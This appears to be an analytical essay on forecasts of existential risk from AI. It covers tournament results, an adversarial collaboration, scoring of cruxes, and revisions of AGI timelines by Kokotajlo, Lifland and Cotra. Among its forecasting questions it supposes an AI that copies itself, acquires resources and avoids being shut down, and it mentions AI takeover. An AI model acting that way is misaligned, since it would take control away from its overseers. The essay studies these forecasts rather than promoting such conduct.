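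The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For extinction the medians were 6% and 1%. The groups differed much more about some causes than others:

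| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about the same |

In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the relevant field. The agreement about natural causes, such as asteroids, suggests that experts don't give higher figures for everything. Forecasters have a long physical record of natural causes to work from but nothing comparable for AI. But people who gave high figures for one human-made risk tended to give high figures for the others. They may generally believe that the world is fragile, or they may expect the risks to increase one another, for example if AI made it easier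 to build biological weapons.

Neither group represents its profession. The experts were willing to spend months on the project, and about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about these risks. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong. The most worried experts may have stayed away too, because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks.

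### How little the arguments moved anyone

Experts and superforecasters did not converge over four months of discussion, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially moved the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind the tournament's design was that the two groups would converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

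The main exception was the risk of extinction from AI. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio of the experts' figure to the superforecasters' fell by only about a third, from 12 to about 8.

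The superforecasters' median fell, whereas it should have risen if the experts had persuaded some of them. All of the convergence came from the experts. The superforecasters may have persuaded them, but Karger offered another explanation, that news during those months showed more people paying attention to AI safety.

The change may also come partly from people dropping out. A commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose five experts begin at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Even if, as Karger thought, the people who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much, their leaving can still move the median, so the safest comparison uses only people who answered at both stages.

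Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views and feel freer to do this when no result will soon show they were wrong. In support, they report that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since someone could sincerely think that AI will stay harmless for ten years and then become very dangerous.

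A Bayesian might also, more defensibly, have kept her estimate because she had already taken the arguments into account. An AI researcher who has heard for years that machines will remain tools learns nothing from hearing it again. This explanation is less plausible for superforecasters who were new to the subject, but the tournament may have been a poor place for them to learn about it. Participants who commented on the announcement said that feedback took a week or more to arrive, that colleagues' notes were hard to follow, and that their teams consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous people. One reported spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast.

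The quality of the discussion also varied. Karger described an exchange that made no progress, in which an expert based her forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised the forecast. If the fact was readily available, the teammate was only correcting an omission.

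### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that present trends would continue.

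Both groups underestimated AI. Four of the questions concerned AI systems' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and their performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Question | Experts' probability for what happened | Superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
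| QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability on each question. All four results reflect the same rapid progress and are far from independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. A forecaster might reasonably trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress after this, but these results do not settle whether fast progress ends in extinction.

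On green technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, the experts by more. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on the earlier one but less accurate on green technology.

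So far, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks have all been close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore hasn't shown whose long-range estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Anyone who gives superforecasters' estimates extra weight in their own, as Robins does with his 60%, needs a reason other than these scores. More questions will be settled in 2030, and the correlations may change, but questions about the next few years may still be a poor test of skill at judging the next eighty.

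### How the form of a question changes tiny estimates

The Institute also asked several hundred members of the public its questions about extinction, and their answers depended enormously on how it asked. At first, their medians were between those of the superforecasters and the experts, at 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same people again after showing them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than before.

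The researchers' list gave these people a scale on which to place a vague feeling that something is very unlikely. The list covered only subjects other than AI, so it did not break the danger from AI into parts. These people had also received no news or arguments about AI.

A scale of this sort can help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. But she had a sensible reason to think that stings kill more people than lightning, and few people have such a comparison for the end of humanity.

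The numbers on the scale can also influence people's answers. When the researchers removed the smallest of their examples, several people picked the new smallest one. They may have meant only "as unlikely as possible". Commenters on the announcement also noticed that the second version expressed probabilities as odds instead of percentages, so the examples might not explain the whole fall. One commenter suggested that a chance of 1 in 1,000 looks larger than a chance of 0.1%, although the two are equal.

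When Karger gave the interview, the Institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect in both groups, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and the experts had already formed careful views. Another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the estimates a great deal. Until someone runs the experiment, readers should compare estimates of tiny risks from two surveys only if both asked in the same way, because a fall from 1% to 0.01% could come entirely from a difference in how the surveys asked.

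### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Critics of the tournament thought that its participants had not engaged deeply enough. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that even a clever person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

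The project included 11 sceptics, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and 11 people who worried about it much more. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants wrote to each other on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read recommended material and questioned outside specialists.

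The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. But the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they did not clearly become more worried. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised hers only to correct a typing error.

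The researchers chose these people for their disagreement, so 0.12% should not be read as the view of superforecasters in general. The comparable estimates in the tournament were higher.

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. They gave these reasons:

- Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk.
- One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.
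- One had moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI that falls short of one.
- One gave no reason.

The first of these looks like a response to new evidence. GPT-4, an AI model, had impressed many people after its release in March 2023, and politicians had begun to discuss the dangers. One of the three halved his estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public statement. But another, who went from 21% to 18%, said he had thought more deeply about regulation, which he had largely left out of his earlier model, and now found it somewhat likely that America and Europe would adopt useful rules. He was both filling a gap in his reasoning and reacting to the news. The person who studied extinct species was using facts that had long been public, and the fifth was deciding which outcomes count as the event.

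These are also people's own accounts, and people can be wrong about what changed their forecasts. To measure the effect of the news separately, the researchers would have needed a similar group who lived through the same two months without joining the discussions. If that group's median had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the arguments would have had no visible effect. A group that heard the arguments but not the news would be harder to find, because anyone interested in AI would have heard about GPT-4. With 11 people on each side, even in a good comparison, a difference could easily have been due to chance.

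The project gives a better answer to the complaint that the two sides misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and each side's summary of its opponents' arguments closely resembled the opponents' own. Both sides' lists of the sceptics' arguments, for example, include the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Karger asked whether anyone really thinks that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 or 100 did not.

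### How to score a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, of which 33 became quick forecasting questions and four received about an hour's thought each. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it didn't.

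Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to change a person's view, which they call its *value of information*. An event therefore makes a poor crux if it is very unlikely, however dramatic, or if it is likely but would change nobody's mind. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If AI does show this, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because conservation of expected evidence requires the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, to equal her current estimate (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%).

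Their published scores match a calculation with *entropy*, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of information is the average fall in entropy from learning about C:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

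For Alice, entropy would fall by 2.1% on average. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it by 100%, so this crux is about a fiftieth as informative. That would have put it among the stronger cruxes for the worried group. Because the measure uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%, as the researchers thought it often should.

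A second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and almost all of their disagreement will be gone.

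The real participants found nothing like this. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The median sceptic would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found such abilities, but she gave that only a 1% chance, so it adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to her expected movement.

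The low starting figure makes this almost inevitable, because under the 1/x rule no question could have a large expected effect, in percentage points, on someone who starts at 0.1%. Measured by entropy, which allows for the low starting figure, the best question for the median sceptic reduced her uncertainty by 9.5%, and the best question for the median worried participant reduced theirs by 5.3%.

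The 5% figure applies to only one question, and the researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises together. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement could be explained by everything that happens before 2030. People may also have pictured different events when they read the same words. Someone who fears AI might imagine a system fighting off a government that tries to switch it off, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory test that only technically meets the definition. They would then expect to react differently to a "yes" even though they agree about what each event would mean.

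Some popular topics scored zero for the median person on either side, including faster American economic growth in the next few years and a requirement that companies test AI models before release. Questions about other people's views were among those that scored best. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried by 2030, and at 0.02% if they didn't. The corresponding question for the worried group was whether respected researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would most likely treat such a change as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable as long as somebody in the group is looking at the information. If everyone is waiting for everyone else, one person's change of mind could spread through the group and look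 like agreement among many independent judges.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the worried group. If the sceptics' 30% were spread over the thousand years at a constant hazard rate, the chance before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. They must therefore think that most of these outcomes would not count as existential catastrophes, or that the danger is very low this century and rises later, or both. Cruxes that have to be settled by 2030 can hardly test beliefs about 2450. The highest-scoring question for the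 worried group, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, had a much later deadline.

### Why a convincing argument may deserve little movement

The sceptics could repeat the arguments for danger accurately but still gave them little weight. Many distrusted theoretical arguments in general and said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. There are reasons to be cautious about an argument even when one cannot find anything wrong with it, so their response was not necessarily stubborn.

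People who make an argument have usually gone looking for it. Suppose 40 researchers each try to find a convincing case that some danger is serious. Each has a 20% chance of succeeding if it is serious and a 5% chance if it isn't. A convincing case from a researcher picked at random therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. But a listener who hears only the best case anyone found learns very little, because at least one researcher is almost certain to succeed if the danger is serious and has an 87% chance of succeeding if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.15. She would learn far more from the number of successes, which should be about eight if the danger is serious and two if it isn't. One sceptic in the collaboration complained similarly that the worried side had spent too long among like-minded people working out stories of doom.

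Long arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One of the worried participants, summarising the sceptics' view, wrote that such arguments run through several steps without direct evidence, rest on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and often turn out to be wrong. This justifies giving them less weight, but perhaps not as little as sceptics want. If an argument has ten steps and each is 95% likely to hold, there is about a 60% chance that all of them do. Suppose the argument would raise a listener's estimate from 2% to 30% if sound and leave it at 2% otherwise. Her estimate should then be about 19%. To stay as low as 3%, she would have to think the argument had less than a 4% chance of being sound.

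How far a listener should update on an argument she finds convincing also depends on how well she judges arguments on that subject. If she is convinced by 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 60% of arguments for false ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a credence of 10% only to about 14%. If clever advocates can convince her of anything, the ratio is 1 and she should not update at all. An expert who is also convinced by 90% of arguments for true conclusions, but by only 10% of arguments for false ones, has a ratio of 9, so the same argument should raise her credence from 10% to 50%.

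These discounts shrink once capable critics have looked for flaws. Suppose 40 people try to refute an argument, and each has a 5% chance of finding the mistake if there is one. An unsound argument has a 13% chance of surviving, while a sound one always survives, so surviving multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by nearly 8. The calculation assumes that the critics search independently and that the audience recognises a successful refutation. The debate about AI only partly meets these conditions. Both sides have had years to search, but after two months of discussion the participants still disagreed about which objections had succeeded.

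The same suspicion applies to the reasons for a low starting estimate. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started by observing that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Each side reasoned from its own choice of past cases, and people can search for comforting comparisons as easily as alarming ones. One worried participant thought that having several reasonable comparisons should at least cast doubt on very confident starting estimates. The case for safety also has many steps, as the case for danger does. Sceptics pointed out that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and their opponents answered that many things must go right for it to survive.

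A forecaster who distrusts her ability to judge arguments has a good reason to stay near her starting estimate when she hears a new argument. But if her starting estimate also came from an argument she found convincing, she has no reason to be sure of it. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.1% because extinction would take many steps, and dismisses the opposing case because it has many steps. She is then applying her distrust of arguments to the opposing case but not to her own.

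## Published revisions of AI forecasts

Few people give a reason each time they change an estimate of a long-run risk. Forecasters of advanced AI do so more often than most, but they usually revise the year by which they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is as likely as not to exist. Many risk estimates depend on that year, because AI can cause a catastrophe only after it is built. If Carlsmith had thought sufficiently advanced AI 90% likely by 2070 instead of 65%, and changed nothing else, his estimate of catastrophe would have been 6.9% instead of 5%. An earlier date can also make a catastrophe more likely once such AI exists, because it leaves less time to make it safe.

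### Two forecasters' medians from 2018 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. That scenario describes AI overtaking humans within a few years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two forecasters' past medians and, where they can give them, their reasons. They now define AGI as an AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The table adds their April 2026 revision and sorts the main changes in their forecasts.

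| Date | Forecaster | Median year | Reason given | Kind of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2050 to 2030 | None in the list | Unclear, and partly a new question |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | AI did better on benchmarks than he expected | Observation |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2050 to 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and another forecaster's revision | Mixed |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Other people's opinions |
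| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from the group's model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | A colleague's argument | Argument, perhaps shaped by events |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and new data | Mixed |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Observation |
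| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Mostly argument |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | New measurements and a lower requirement | Mixed |

Lifland's revision of July 2022 is the clearest response to evidence. He wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests that the persuasion tournament also asked about. Those scores were not available a year earlier. He raised his probability that AI would transform the world by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.

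His revision of July 2025 had two causes. The group had corrected an error in its model, which he could in principle have found earlier. He also cites "downlift", meaning new evidence that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down. He doesn't say how far either would have moved his estimate alone, so nobody can divide the two-year change between them.

Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision is hard to classify as a response to new evidence or to a new argument. He credited it mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master certain benchmarks and then how long it would take to close the gap between benchmarks and real work. But he added that the argument probably convinced him because events, such as the slowdown in the gains from training models on ever more text, had shaped his intuitions. If he is right, the argument and the events might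 each have failed to change his forecast alone, so it may only make sense to report their joint effect.

The largest move on the list, made in 2020, was from 2050 to 2030 and has no stated reason. Part of it may come from a change in the question. The 2050 figure was converted from a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the 2030 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Kokotajlo has since recalled replacing the numbers he disagreed with in the spreadsheet of a forecasting model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published that September, and getting a median of about 2030. He thinks this changed his intuitions but finds it hard to be sure. If so, the update came largely from arguments, but OpenAI had also released GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, that June.

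Even this careful list depends on memory. Lifland twice writes that he forgets why he changed his mind, and successive entries disagree about whether Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in early or late 2022. Given what the hindsight experiments found, a reason written down at the time deserves more trust than one given years later.

A forecast date can also move later because time passes. If the hazard rate is constant, each year without AGI moves the median one year later. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from about the middle of 2027 to December 2030. Under a constant hazard rate, the passage of that year explains one year of the roughly three-and-a-half-year shift, and the rest must have other causes.

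Other forecasters changed direction at similar times. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt became more doubtful that powerful AI would arrive within three years. He calculated that, at the pace he saw, AI was four years from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Over 2025 he moved his median for the full automation of AI research from about January 2032 to January 2034, though he partly reconstructed the earlier figure afterwards. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a good deal faster.

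### A change of statistic reported as a change of mind

When Kokotajlo and Lifland released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that they had delayed their prediction. The Guardian's headline said that a leading AI expert had put back his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Their forecasts had moved later, but the articles exaggerated the change by comparing different statistics.

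The year in the title *AI 2027* was roughly the mode, the single most likely year. The newspapers compared it with later figures that were medians or close to medians. The median can fall years after the mode, so switching from one to the other looks like a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the group published the scenario, so by January 2026 it had moved by about two and a half years. The delay looks a year longer if measured from the 2027 in the scenario's title. Some articles also took the default forecast on the group's website to be Kokotajlo's, but it used the assumptions of Lifland, who had always expected AGI later. A reader who compared 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 would see a delay of seven and a half years, about three times the actual change in Kokotajlo's view.

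The group calculated the website's figure by setting every input of the model to its median value. The resulting date can differ from the median of all the dates the model could produce. Suppose AGI requires two breakthroughs, and each is equally likely to come in 2028, 2030 or 2034, independently of the other. The median for each is 2030, so setting both to their medians gives 2030 for AGI. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 4 in 9, so the median date for AGI is 2034.

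The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame for the confusion because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or new modes. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Forecasters can prevent most such errors by always reporting the same statistic for the same event.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

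Three months later, the two forecasters moved back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their forecasts for the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

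Their model relies on METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo's two main changes were to lower his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and to lower the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

A simplified calculation shows how the two changes combine. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The horizon must then double 12.6 times to reach three years (6,000 hours) and 11.0 times to reach one year. The table gives the number of months until AI meets the requirement.

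| | Three-year tasks needed | One-year tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 69 | 60 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 50 | 44 |

The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 of the 25 months, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower requirement accounts for the other 6 to 9. The group's model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, but the example suggests that the doubling time mattered more than the requirement.

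Most of the change in the estimated doubling time came from new evidence. METR had published updated measurements that showed a faster trend, and the newest AI models continued that trend. But the forecasters also mention further analysis of data they already had, which counts as a new argument.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That is an observation too, but he used it to change a judgement about how much ability the job requires. The model's score also helped raise METR's trend, so he has counted the same evidence twice unless the model impressed him in a way the score doesn't measure, for example by being more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested. That is possible, since the group also cites rapid growth in the use of AI for programming.

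In August 2026 the group changed its method and its dates hardly moved. Kokotajlo and Lifland had come to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They gave the most weight to uplift. In its simple form, the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

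waiting time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives a required increase from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The forecasters also warned that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before settling his figures for it.

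One person choosing the inputs to three methods can easily steer them all towards the date he already has in mind without noticing, and Kokotajlo had plenty of room to do so. He chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt, and got a wait of 21 months. Surveys of staff at Anthropic, after a correction, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have shortened the wait to 15 months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, would have lengthened it to 44 months. The agreement between the three methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three people had each applied one method independently.

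The group also clarified the question in August. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were ambiguous because the group's documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, while some forecasters assumed there would be none. The August dates are therefore not directly comparable with older ones.

### Cotra's model and her revision of 2022

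In 2020, Kokotajlo adapted a model that Cotra had developed for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Cotra's model forecasts when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning software with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation needed to train such an AI from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computing power of a human brain. Better algorithms reduce this requirement. She also estimated how much computation someone could afford, given how fast computation was becoming cheaper and spending was growing. The forecast is the year in which the affordable amount catches up with the requirement.

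According to *Biological Anchors*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own opinion at the time was close to this. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance:

- She lowered the bar. She had imagined that AI would need to automate most scientific work, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the rest.
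- She thought that the first such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make them cheaper to train.
- She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a much larger language model would be sufficient.
- She allowed for rising investment, and for AI itself, to speed up research.
- She had seen AI continue to improve with scale, and some benchmark scores rise faster than forecasters had predicted.
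- She corrected her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

The first four reasons are arguments, the fifth is evidence and the last corrects an error. Some evidence also counted against the revision, since companies had been slower than Cotra expected to turn language models into products. She said the revision came mostly from thinking and talking to people.

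Her move from 15% to 35% multiplied the odds by about 3. She described this ratio as how much more likely her observations and "logical updates" were if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 than if it wouldn't. She was treating the discovery of an argument as something she had learned, much as Garber did with Einstein's calculation. But because she gave a single ratio for both, a reader can't tell how much of the change came from her observations and how much from new arguments.

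Cotra wrote about pressures on her judgement. A large revision might make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to change her estimate too little. But most of the people around her expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard almost nobody say that her dates were too early. A forecaster in such a group hears a selected set of arguments.

She has since estimated a 50% chance of reaching a weaker milestone by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave about a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by then. The gap between the two estimates overstates how much she changed her mind, because the later milestone is easier to reach.

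### The parameter that mattered most

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra's model had got most of the difficult parts right, including the role of ever larger data centres, and that most of its error came from one number. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year. Later estimates from the research organisation Epoch, which John Crox compiled in a 2025 assessment of a similar model, put the figure at about 200%.

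*Effective compute* is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold each year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.8 for the growth of computation itself, against a measured 3.6. Alexander describes the total distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant rates, the number of years needed to cover it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

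| | Computation grows 2.8-fold a year | Computation grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 30% a year | 22 years | 18 years |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 13 years | 12 years |

The calculation gives an earlier date than Cotra's 2052 because it leaves out the slowdown in growth she expected. It still shows why Alexander attributes the 10-year difference mainly to algorithms, which account for 6 to 8.5 of those years, depending on the order in which the inputs are changed.

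It also explains why the strange-looking anchors mattered less. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, whereas an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The tenfold error in prices that Cotra corrected in 2022 therefore moved her date by only about two years. Her list of reasons dealt with the rate of algorithmic progress only indirectly.

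The 200% figure is uncertain, and the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers soon exhaust the easy improvements on an old benchmark, but many easy ones remain at the frontier.

### What a reader could have seen in 2020

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated the computing power of the brain and extrapolated the growth of supercomputers. His hardware forecast was off by only two years, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A graph can show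 only the first of these, and a forecaster who doesn't know both of the others can't reliably predict the date.

He concluded that Cotra's method gave very little information about when AGI would arrive. Separately, his own understanding of AI led him to think that her dates were too late. In 2025 he wrote that the flaws in her work had been obvious at the time. The two conclusions need to be tested separately against what people knew in 2020.

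The first conclusion holds up fairly well. Cotra wrote in her report that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this admission as a reason for caution. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model's conclusions were too confident because it used single fixed values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress, an objection that required no later data.

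But ignorance is a reason to widen a forecast, not to move it earlier. Suppose the waiting time from 2020 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 32 years and a 10% chance of being under 11. The chance of arrival by 2030 is then 8%. Doubling the spread raises that chance to 24% and leaves the median at 2052. A reader who accepted Yudkowsky's first point in 2020 should have assigned much higher probabilities to both an early arrival and a very late one.

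Whether people could have seen that the median was too late depends largely on one paper, Cotra's main source. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not practise on transformative AI. That was reasonable, but people could also have argued for a faster rate, on the grounds that progress slows when a problem is nearly solved.

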